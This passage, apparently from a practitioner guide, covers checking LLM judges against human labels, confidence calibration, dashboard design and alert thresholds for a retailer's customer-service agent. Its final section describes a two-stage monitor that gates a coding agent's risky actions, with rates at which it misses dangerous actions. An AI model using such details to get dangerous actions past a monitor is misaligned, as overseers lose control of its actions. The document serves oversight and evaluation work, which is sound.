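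The retailer's team might start with the rule that the agent must apologise for a late delivery. After labelling forty conversations, they read an answer that apologises four times but never gives a new delivery date, and they add a rule about dates. Because their first forty labels still follow the old criteria, a comparison with the judge would count some of the team's own inconsistency as the judge's error. To avoid this, the team can debate the criteria over a first batch of about 50 conversations, settle the wording, and then label a fresh sample. A new version of the agent will make mistakes that nobody has seen, so somebody should read its answers with an open mind before reusing the old criteria.

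A single figure for agreement between model and human graders can hide large differences between tasks. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with human graders on summaries and on answers drawn from supplied documents. Which model judged best depended on the task and the quality being graded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at judging whether a summary kept to its source, but among the weakest at judging whether it was complete.

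Li and colleagues also found that judges were worse at detecting unsupported claims in longer answers. Short answers were mostly either fully supported or severely unsupported, which are easy to tell apart. Long answers more often mixed supported and unsupported claims, and one of the weaker judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept giving them full marks. The retailer may find the same with disputes, which run longer than delivery queries and usually involve more money. If disputes are a tenth of the traffic, a judge could be nearly useless on them and still agree well with people overall.

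However, breaking the results down leaves few conversations in each group. Of 200 random conversations, about 20 would be disputes, and perhaps two to four of those would have bad answers. The retailer will need to label more disputes, and find more bad ones, without using the judge to choose them. Picking conversations that the judge failed would make the judge look better at catching bad answers than it is. Customer complaints are a more independent source, though they over-represent the blatant errors that customers notice.

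### Correct the pass rate for the judge's known errors

The labels also allow the retailer to correct the judge's figures. Suppose that the judge now passes or fails each conversation, and "good" means correct and complete, a higher standard than the monitor's. Let *a* be the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *b* the share of bad answers that it passes. If a share *g* of all answers is really good, the passes come from two groups:

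observed pass rate = *a* × *g* + *b* × (1 − *g*)

Solving for *g* gives the correction:

*g* = (observed pass rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. When 90% of the agent's answers are good, the judge passes 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 84% of them. When only 80% are good, it passes 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 78%. The head of customer service sees the pass rate fall by six points, but the share of good answers has fallen by ten and the share of bad answers has doubled. The correction recovers the true shares of good answers, (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 90% and (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 80%.

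This judge shrinks every change in the share of good answers to 60% of its real size, because *a* − *b* is 0.60. It also understates that share when it is above 75% and overstates it when it is below, so an agent with half its answers wrong would show a pass rate of 60%. If *a* and *b* were equal, the judge would pass good and bad answers at the same rate, and no formula could recover the share of good answers from its scores.

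Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this formula from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They add a *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true figure. The range has to allow for chance in two places, the conversations that the judge marked and the human labels behind *a* and *b*. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, it is *g* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of

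[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *g*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ ] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *p* is the observed pass rate over *n* conversations, and people have labelled *m*₀ bad answers and *m*₁ good ones. With 1,000 judged conversations, 50 labelled bad answers and 150 labelled good ones, the retailer's 90% comes with a margin of about 8 points either way. Running the judge on a million conversations would bring the margin down only to about 7.5, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

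The retailer could get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using only human labels. If people label 200 random conversations and find 180 good, their estimate is also 90%, with a margin of about 4 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, a small judge (GPT-4.1-mini) was accurate enough.

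A judge is more useful for spotting changes, since the retailer can reuse the same labels every day. If *a* and *b* stay the same, errors in estimating them largely cancel when the retailer compares 1,000 conversations from one day with 1,000 from another. The ten-point fall then has a margin of about 6 points.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers changes, and that several rival methods do not. In one simulation, they kept the share at 50% in the material being estimated and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled sample. Their estimate stayed accurate, while the others became less so. But the correction assumes that the judge treats a good answer, or a bad one, the same way in both samples, and they acknowledge that a change in length or style could break this assumption.

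An update to the agent could easily change the judge's error rates. Suppose a new version writes longer answers, and the judge now passes 45% of bad ones instead of 30%. Quality falls from 90% to 80%, but the observed pass rate only drops from 84% to 81%. With the old value of *b*, the retailer would calculate (0.81 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 85%, and miss half of the fall. The error rates can change like this even if nobody modifies the judge, because it is grading different answers. This is why step 6 includes changes to the agent.

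The formula extends to marks from 1 to 5, but the retailer would then need a five-by-five table of error rates, with enough labelled examples of every mark. Correcting answers to yes-or-no questions takes much less labelling. Li and colleagues instead adjusted judges' scores to bring them closer to human ones, and found that this sometimes increased the bias.

### When people disagree about the right answer

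All of this assumes the human labels are correct. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues at the customer-service software company Sprinklr tested how far that assumption holds. Three people and two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 conversations between automated voice agents and retail or telecoms customers. The table gives some of the telecoms results. Its last column covers both industries and shows how much the three people differed, measured as the gap between their highest and lowest figures divided by their average.

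| Metric | Main human labeller | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Spread among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency: fewest turns needed, divided by turns taken | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Confirmation recall: share of necessary clarifying questions that the agent asked | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Irreversible-action safety: share of risky actions taken only after the customer confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
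| Safety recall: confirmations requested, divided by confirmations required | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Goal achieved after the agent misheard | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

The judges came close to people on turn efficiency and clarifying questions in both industries. In retail, they were also fairly close on whether the agent got details such as order numbers right. These metrics have clear definitions, and much of the scoring is counting.

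The people and the judges disagreed most on the two safety metrics. The judges were stricter, although Singh and colleagues write the opposite. By the paper's own definitions, a higher score means a safer agent, and the judges gave lower scores. People found that the telecoms agents had almost always obtained confirmation before a risky action, while the judges found that they had done so about one time in five. The retail gap was smaller, with scores of 0.69 from the main labeller and 0.51 and 0.43 from the judges. A dashboard using these judges would have shown a serious safety problem that the labellers did not find.

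Singh and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the judges treat handovers to human staff. When a customer's SIM card is locked, for example, passing the call to a person is safe and correct. The instructions for scoring such cases are hard to word clearly, and the judges sometimes credited the agent for handing over a risky action and sometimes marked it down for leaving the task unfinished. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by rewriting the instructions. The retailer's judge could make the same mistake whenever the agent rightly refers a refund to the team leader.

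Singh and colleagues consider the safety metrics good candidates for correction because the three people broadly agreed about safety. Rewriting the instructions first would be wiser, because a judge that switches between two interpretations of the same behaviour has no stable error rate to correct.

For the last two rows of the table, the people disagreed with each other. In one set of telecoms conversations, three people counted an average of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns to recover from an error, while GPT-4.1's average works out at about 0.2. To match them, the retailer would have to multiply GPT-4.1's figure by 6, 22 or 9 respectively. For turn efficiency in the same conversations, the three multipliers are between 0.90 and 0.97, so it hardly matters whose labels the retailer uses.

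More labels from the first person would only show more precisely how that person counts, not whether that way of counting is right. Someone has to define where a recovery begins and ends, then check that two people following the definition reach similar totals. The judge is evidently not doing the task correctly either, since no recovery can take less than one turn.

This study compares human and judge averages over many conversations, which is an easier test than agreement on each one. A judge that scores one conversation too high and the next too low can match the human average and be wrong both times. Singh and colleagues also argue that simple rescaling should work in retail, because human and judge scores across the ten metrics correlated at 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, compared with only 0.30 and 0.59 in telecoms. But in retail, recovery turns reach 2.5 while every other metric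 stays below 1, and that single point produces much of the correlation. Without it, the correlation for GPT-4.1 drops to about 0.70.

### What a stated confidence is worth

The retailer can check its agent's 0.93 in much the same way, but it should first find out where the number comes from. Engineers usually get a confidence value by asking the model for one, by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often it gives the same answer, or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. Repeating the question measures only consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

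To test confidence calibration, the retailer groups labelled answers into bands by stated confidence and counts how many in each band were right. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 models available by mid-2025. Each model judged 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The paper's percentages for GPT-4.1 give the following results.

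| Stated confidence | Pairs | Judged correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Above 90, up to 95 | 129 | 107 | 83% |
| Above 85, up to 90 | 127 | 69 | 54% |
| 85 or below | 90 | 41 | 46% |

(The top three bands would also include any values very close to zero, which a judge choosing the better of two answers should seldom give.)

If confidence were perfectly calibrated, accuracy would be roughly 93% in the second row and 88% in the third. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. If GPT-4.1's confidence were 90 for every pair in the third row, that row would contribute (127/350) × (90 − 54), or about 13 points. Tian and colleagues report a total of 26 points.

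The confidence values are far too high, but they still help separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The judge was right much more often when it gave a confidence of 91 to 95 than when it gave 86 to 90. If the retailer accepted every verdict with a confidence above 85, it would accept 260 of the 350, including 80 wrong ones. Raising the cut-off to 90 would leave 133 accepted verdicts, 22 of them wrong. No one could have predicted the size of this effect from the confidence values alone.

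Most of the other judges were overconfident too, and the least accurate were among the most overconfident. Llama-3.3-70B was right on 42% of pairs, with a calibration error of 47 points, and Mistral-Nemo was right on 20%, with an error of 74 points. Random guessing would be right on half the pairs, so they were evidently hard enough to mislead the weaker models. Overconfidence may well be milder on ordinary customer questions and in newer judges.

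Asking the question ten times and counting the answers did not reliably help. GPT-4.1's calibration error rose from 26 to 35 points under that method, because it usually gave the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Combining different models worked better. A majority vote among judges was right on 80% of pairs, more than any single judge that simply stated its confidence, and had a calibration error of about 11 points. But a vote helps only where the judges make different mistakes.

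The retailer can build its own table from the 200 conversations its staff have already labelled, as long as it kept the agent's confidence values. If it divides the answers into four confidence bands of 50, and 80% of the answers in a band are right, the margin of error for that band is around 11 points. That is enough to show whether answers marked 0.93 are right nine times in ten or closer to half the time, but telling 80% from 85% would take several times as many labels.

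## Choose how to show scores and confidence

Suppose the retailer's new table shows that answers marked 0.93 are right about 80% of the time. The dashboard could show the reviewer the original 0.93, a corrected 0.80, a phrase such as "probably right", or nothing. Researchers have compared some of these options for single answers, but there is much less evidence on averages and trends, so designers have to rely more on arithmetic and judgement for those.

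### Show the score or withhold it

Some of the best evidence for showing confidence comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other saw the aid's confidence as it changed during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

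In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that a confidence display could change people's reliance without improving their decisions. They asked 72 people to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, spread evenly across five levels of the AI's confidence. Participants made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw a message that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had verified these figures.

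When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the message chose its prediction more often than those who did not. Without the message, they followed the AI about equally often at every confidence level. The message therefore improved trust calibration, but it did not make the final decisions more accurate.

Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. When its confidence was low, people were even less likely than the AI to be right, so switching to their own judgement did not help. When its confidence was high, they usually agreed with it already. Each of the eight versions of the experiment had only nine people, so the study could have missed a small improvement. But Zhang and colleagues' explanation is convincing, and designers can use it to test whether showing low confidence will help a reviewer,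 which it does only if she can then do better than the AI. The retailer's reviewer can look up the order and the returns policy, and may find facts the agent missed. If the dashboard shows her only the answer and a low score, she is in much the same position as Zhang's participants.

An overall accuracy figure gives people even less help with individual cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned that an AI had been about 76% accurate. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they would have scored about 76% by accepting every answer. Adding explanations made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.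 The experiment was small (about 27 people, judging by its statistics), but it shows that publishing a good track record does not ensure that people will use the system well.

There is also a case for hiding the AI's verdict. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on amplified oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), tested different kinds of help for people checking facts. Showing them the AI's label, confidence and explanation led to overreliance, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The first display combined three things, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the overreliance came from the confidence value.

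The same study found that using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than either alone. So confidence can be useful even if reviewers never see it. The retailer could use the agent's confidence to decide which conversations a reviewer reads, then show her the conversation, the order record and the policy without the confidence score. For large refunds, it could reveal the score after she has recorded a verdict. This would slow her down, but the retailer would have a record of how often she changes her mind and whether she is right to.

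If the retailer's table shows that high-confidence answers are right no more often than low-confidence ones, the retailer should remove the confidence score. Reviewers cannot use it to tell right answers from wrong ones, however clearly the dashboard presents it.

### Numbers or words

Language models can express uncertainty in ordinary sentences, which many people find easier to understand than probabilities. But small changes in wording can affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

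| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Few writers would expect a 32-point difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident". An agent that chooses freely between them could change how much people rely on it without being any more or less likely to be right. The retailer would do better to choose two or three fixed phrases, define the range of measured accuracy each one covers, and test how its own reviewers respond to them.

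Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in a fuller task. They had 404 people with internet access answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from an invented search engine, based on real answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. They chose the questions so that four of the search engine's eight answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

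| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The improvement was statistically significant with first-person hedges but not with impersonal ones. Even with first-person hedges, people did slightly worse than those who had no AI, and much worse on the questions the AI got wrong. These results are little evidence about whether to use AI in general, because the search engine in the study gave the wrong answer half the time, and few companies would deploy one that inaccurate.

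The researchers placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so the hedges gave no information about accuracy. They seem to have worked partly by making people more cautious in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. This caution helped because the AI was often wrong. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which could lead people to rely too little on a good system.

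Randomly placed hedges could do harm with a more accurate agent. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, a hedge would improve accuracy only on answers with less than about a 57% chance of being right. Hedging answers that are right 90% of the time would lower overall accuracy by 9 points, because people would lose 10.5 points on the right answers and gain only 1.5 on the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues did not plan this part of their analysis in advance, and the figures come from eight questions, so the 57% is only a rough guide. Still, the results suggest that the retailer should save hedges for answers in its least reliable bands.

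### Between the model's confidence and the reader's

Models may have useful information about their own accuracy that their readers never see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap with 301 people and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants read the model's answer and explanation without seeing this confidence score, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

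The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' own confidence and 59% to 60% for participants' estimates. Participants were also badly overconfident in the models on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. They did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the retailer's dashboard, an answer with a 100-word justification could seem safer than one with a single-sentence justification just because it is longer.

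Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers with low, medium or high confidence, whatever their real confidence. People's estimates followed the wording. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because nobody used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The models are also old now.

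Matching the wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate. They knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer in 82% of their responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in Zhang's experiment, people could recognise a doubtful answer but could not supply a better one.

All this assumes that the model's confidence is worth showing. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are still overconfident on average. They are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A single correction, such as subtracting 13 points from every confidence value, might therefore be right on average, but it would still leave disputes looking too safe and make delivery questions look more doubtful than they are. A separate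 table for each type of request would be better, if the retailer has enough labelled answers to fill it.

It could then replace the agent's 0.93 with the result from the table: "40 of 50 checked answers with a score like this were right." The reviewer would see a measured frequency instead of the agent's own confidence estimate, and she could judge from the 50 how much evidence supports it. Zhang and colleagues chose frequencies over percentages because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better, but did not compare the two formats themselves.

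### One total or several parts

A single score doesn't show what produced it. An explanation of the immune system for a young child might get 3 out of 5 for suitability because it uses simple words but describes cells as soldiers with guns. Someone who sees only the 3 has to read the explanation to find out what went wrong. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that marks the relevant fragments of a text, describes what each one does, and has an LLM judge rate each as good or bad. The tool also groups similar fragments from different texts, which makes inconsistent ratings easier to spot.

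Ten people who had worked with language models used this tool and a second version that gave only an overall score and justification for each text. They reviewed advertisements and short horror stories, looking for problems in both the texts and the judge's assessments. With the fragments, they found an average of 3.4 problems with the judge's assessments, compared with 2.3 with only overall scores. They also felt more able to fix the problems they found in the texts.

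Participants found an average of 2.7 problems in the texts themselves with fragments and 3.6 with overall scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some said that the fragments made them lose sight of structure and coherence. For the retailer, fragments would therefore be most useful to the engineer who checks the judge. A reviewer who wants to know whether a customer got a sensible answer still needs to read the whole conversation.

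Seven of the ten participants used the scores to decide what to read, often starting with texts scored 0% or 100%, even when they did not understand the scores. One moved on when a text had 100% and its summary seemed sensible. These habits leave errors unread in texts that the judge wrongly scored 100% and in texts with mid-range scores.

The tool's scoring could put serious errors in that middle range. Its overall score is the percentage of fragments rated good, so a customer-service answer with nine good fragments and one wrong refund would score 90%, the same as an answer with nine good fragments and a missing greeting. The retailer can avoid this by making some criteria decisive, so that any answer with a wrong refund appears as a failure. It should also put a few randomly chosen conversations in the reading queue, because people will not choose the ordinary-looking ones themselves.

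When a dashboard does combine its parts, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, let the viewer change that decision. Their public dashboard rates 18 AI models on four kinds of large-scale risk named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A slider changes how much a model's general capability affects its rating, on the reasoning that a capable model can do more harm. If *s* is the model's safety score, *c* its capability score and *w* the position of the slider from 0 to 1, the rating is

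*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose a capable model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 50, and a weaker one has scores of 70 and 10. With the slider at 0, their ratings are 85 and 70. Halfway along, they are about 65 and 79, which puts the weaker model ahead. At 1, the safety tests no longer count. Moving the slider shows viewers that the ranking depends on the chosen weights as well as the test results. On a company's own dashboard, it would also let a manager choose the weights that favour the version she already prefers. The retailer should agree the weights for a launch decision before anyone sees the results, and keep the slider for exploring the results.

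The dashboard can also switch between a model's average result and its worst case, which uses the lowest score the model received on each test item when the researchers varied the wording or setting. Worst-case scores are between 14 and 37 points lower than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 49. The retailer's average of 4.4 also hid twenty disastrous conversations, which the dashboard could have revealed by showing the number of conversations graded 1 next to the average.

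A worst-case score needs careful reading too, because chance alone can lower it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each version of a test, independent of its other results. With five versions of every test, its average score would be about 90%, but its worst-case score would be about 59%, because it would pass all five versions only that often (0.9 to the power of 5). Adding more versions would lower the worst-case score further without any change in the model. The model's inconsistency may still matter, since someone who wants harmful help can try several wordings. But worst-case scores are comparable between models only if each was tested on the same number of versions.

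Showing what makes up a total can also reveal how little evidence supports it. On this dashboard, the rating for loss of control comes entirely from one set of forced-choice questions that test for power-seeking or self-preservation. Viewers see this only if they expand the row.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard freely and then rate their own understanding. Twenty of them said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Twelve said they could tell missing measurements from poor performance. Sixteen said they understood how the capability weight affected the ranking, and 15 said the dashboard encouraged them to try other settings.

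Nobody checked whether the volunteers were right or compared the dashboard with a simpler one. People often think they understand a display better than they do, so the low figures are more informative than the high ones. About half of these volunteers said they did not know the limits of a score, even though the dashboard was designed to make its evidence visible. Designers should state those limits beside the score, because many people will not work them out from the methodology.

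### A snapshot or a trend

A figure of 92% means something different if it was 97% last week. A trend line shows the change and may help reviewers adjust their trust as the agent gets better or worse. None of these experiments compared a single figure with a trend line, so the case for trend lines rests on reasoning alone.

If the judge passes 92% of 1,000 conversations a day, chance will usually move the daily figure by up to 1.7 points either way. The figure for the 100 or so conversations about disputes will usually move by up to about 5 points. Without a shaded band showing this normal variation, the head of customer service may call a meeting about a two-point dip in disputes, or credit a chance rise to something she did that week.

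Designers often smooth out this variation by plotting a seven-day average, but the average is slow to show a real change. If the pass rate suddenly drops by six points, the average falls by less than one point on the first day and takes a week to show the full drop. Plotting the daily figures with the band around them would show the drop on the first day, since six points is more than three times the normal variation.

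The line should also mark every change to the agent, the judge or the returns policy. If the score jumps on the day of an update, the agent may have improved, or the judge may be more lenient towards its new style. Without the mark, a viewer would probably assume that the agent had improved. The vertical scale should stay fixed, because a two-point fall looks trivial on a scale from 0 to 100 and alarming on one from 88 to 94.

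A trend line that stays flat and green for months might lead reviewers to miss failures. People in the simulated cockpit stopped noticing failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Nobody seems to have tested this on a dashboard, but the possibility is another reason to keep adding random conversations to the queue when the line looks good.

### With or without the margin of error

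An estimate of 90% from 200 checked conversations could be about 4 points too high or too low. If the company requires 90% before the agent can handle warranty claims, nobody yet knows whether the agent has reached that level. A tile that shows only "90%" would make the decision look settled. Managers can also use the margin to work out how many conversations they would need to check for a more certain answer. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 860 in total.

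It is less clear whether people read margins correctly. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that even experts misread numbers and charts that show uncertainty. They also describe a 2023 experiment on house prices in which people saw an AI's uncertainty as a group of dots, each representing an equally likely price. This made them slow down and think more analytically. Slower thinking is useful before a launch decision, but a reviewer with 67 alerts may not have time for it.

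A range written in plain words, such as "probably between 86 and 94 in every 100", suits tiles that inform occasional, important decisions. A reviewer working through a queue may need only the number of checked cases behind each confidence value. Scores should have no decimal places where the margin is several points wide. The EU dashboard displays ratings such as 73.5 and 67.5 without a margin, which suggests a precision that its viewers cannot check.

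No margin covers every kind of error. The range from 86 to 94 accounts only for chance in which 200 conversations the staff drew. The tile has to show in other ways the risk that labellers misunderstood the policy or that an update has been made since.

### A new version of "Quality 92%"

The retailer's dashboard has a tile that reads "Quality 92%", which is the share of September's 30,000 conversations that the judge passed. Staff later checked a random sample of 200 and found 180 good answers and 20 bad ones. The judge had passed 176 of the good answers and 8 of the bad ones, for a total of 184, also 92%.

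The old number looks nearly right, since the true figure is probably close to 90%. But the judge passed 8 of the 20 bad answers, which matters a lot to anyone who doesn't read the answers it passes. The new tile replaces the single number with seven short lines.

| Line on the new tile | Reason for including it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "About 90 in every 100 answers were good" | It gives the result of human checks as a frequency | Partial: Zhang and colleagues' frequency display improved trust calibration, but for single predictions |
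| "Probably between 86 and 94" | It shows whether the result settles a decision | Mixed: showing uncertainty can make people think harder, but experts also misread it |
| "People checked 200 of 30,000 conversations (0.7%), chosen at random" | It shows how much evidence there is and how staff chose it | Reasoned only |
| "The judge passed 92%, including 8 of the 20 bad answers people found" | It separates the judge's verdict from the human result and reveals its misses | Reasoned only |
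| "Disputes: 16 of 20 good, too few to be sure" | It shows a part that the total might hide | Partial: ten people found more of a judge's errors with fragments, but nobody tested types of request |
| "Not tested on warranty claims" | It states a limit that viewers may not notice | Reasoned: Emmerson and colleagues' survey shows the need, but not that such a line works |
| "Last validated 1 October. Agent, judge and policy unchanged since" | It shows whether the result still applies | Reasoned only |

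Seven lines are too many for a small tile. The first two lines and the validation date should always be visible, with the others one click away. The warning about warranty claims should move to the front whenever someone is deciding whether to add them. The retailer should decide what green and red mean before designers use either as a background. If the required level is 90% and the range is 86 to 94%, neither colour would be right.

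If the engineers update the agent on 5 October, the 90 no longer applies to the system in use. The tile should show "No result yet for the current version" and move the old estimate into its history. The judge's daily pass rate can stay on the screen while staff label a new sample. A sudden fall in that rate would be a reason to start checking that day, although the rate will not show how good the new version is.

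## Set alert thresholds to the rarity of failures and the time reviewers have

Unlike the quality tile, which people can check whenever they choose, an alert needs immediate attention. The retailer's monitor gives every conversation a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alert. At the current threshold, the monitor catches 18 of the day's 20 bad conversations and raises 49 false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more bad conversations but raise more false alarms.

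### Why one threshold moves both errors

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain this tradeoff with a test for glaucoma, a disease that usually comes with high eye pressure. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Readings below 10 rule the disease out and readings above 40 confirm it, but those in between could come from either kind of eye. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and misdiagnose some healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 finds more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones, because both kinds have readings between 20 and 30.

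They give a similar example for breast X-rays. A radiologist who follows up every woman with at least a 5% chance of cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and follows up 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2%, she finds 95 of every 100 cancers and follows up 50 of every 100 healthy women. If one woman in 100 has cancer, then for every 2,000 women she finds 3 more cancers at the lower threshold and sends 594 more healthy women for further tests.

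Better evidence can reduce both missed failures and false alarms, because it separates failures from normal cases more clearly. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on how common failures are and how serious each error is.

### The rule for the best threshold

Swets and colleagues give a formula for that place, which engineers derived in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. In dashboard terms, it is

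*S* = (good items ÷ bad items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ gain from a catch)

The harm from a false alarm is how much worse it is than not flagging the same good item. The gain from a catch is how much better it is than missing the same bad item. Starting from a very strict threshold, the first steps down usually catch many bad items for few false alarms, and later steps catch fewer. The retailer should keep lowering the threshold until the slope, which is the rise in the hit rate divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate, has fallen to *S*.

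Suppose the monitor also has a strict setting, which catches 70% of bad conversations and flags 1% of good ones. Switching from this to the current setting (90% and 5%) raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4, a slope of 5. A false alarm costs £2 of the reviewer's time, and catching a bad conversation saves £98 after the cost of the check.

| | 20 bad conversations in 1,000 | 2 bad conversations in 1,000 |
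|---|---|---|
| *S* | 49 × 2/98 = 1 | 499 × 2/98 = 10.2 |
| Extra bad conversations caught by the current setting | 4 | 0.4 |
| Extra false alarms | 39 | 40 |
| Value of the extra catches | £392 | £39 |
| Cost of the extra false alarms | £78 | £80 |
| Better setting | Current | Strict |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, but the agent has improved, so the threshold no longer catches enough failures to justify its false alarms. Whoever updates the agent should also review the threshold.

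The rule is simpler if the monitor's score is a well-calibrated probability. The reviewer should then open any conversation with more than a 2% chance of being bad, because at 2% the expected saving equals the £2 cost of checking. This cut-off stays the same when failures become rarer, as long as engineers recalibrate the probabilities. Since 2% is the minimum for an alert, the share of alerts that are correct can be much higher.

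Few companies can put a price on a false promise to a customer or a leak of personal data. But the formula uses only the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, and a manager may find it easier to say how many false alarms she would accept to catch one more leak. Swets and colleagues also warn about software that sets a threshold to maximise correct decisions. With 20 bad conversations in 1,000, the strict setting classifies 984 correctly and the current one 949, so such software would choose the strict setting no matter how much a missed conversation cost.

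The formula also assumes that the reviewer handles each alert equally well, no matter how many false alerts came before it. That assumption becomes less safe as failures become rarer.

### 100,000 actions and one monitor

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a monitor in real use. In auto mode, the monitor decides whether the coding agent may take an action, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip the monitor, which checks riskier actions such as running commands. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, either allows an action or flags it. A second stage reasons about the same evidence for each flagged action and can clear it.

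The first stage alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the monitor flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage can only remove flags, so it cannot catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed.

Even so, the second stage probably does better than a stricter first-stage threshold would. If the first stage's scores followed overlapping bell curves of equal width, a common simplification, a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.4% of harmless actions would miss about 41% of dangerous ones. The second stage has the same false-alarm rate but misses far fewer dangerous actions, which suggests that its reasoning separates dangerous actions from harmless ones better than the first stage's scores do.

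This table shows what these rates would mean for a review queue if agents took 100,000 actions a day and human reviewers checked every flag, spending three minutes on each. The table's base rates are invented because Anthropic does not say how often its agents attempt something dangerous.

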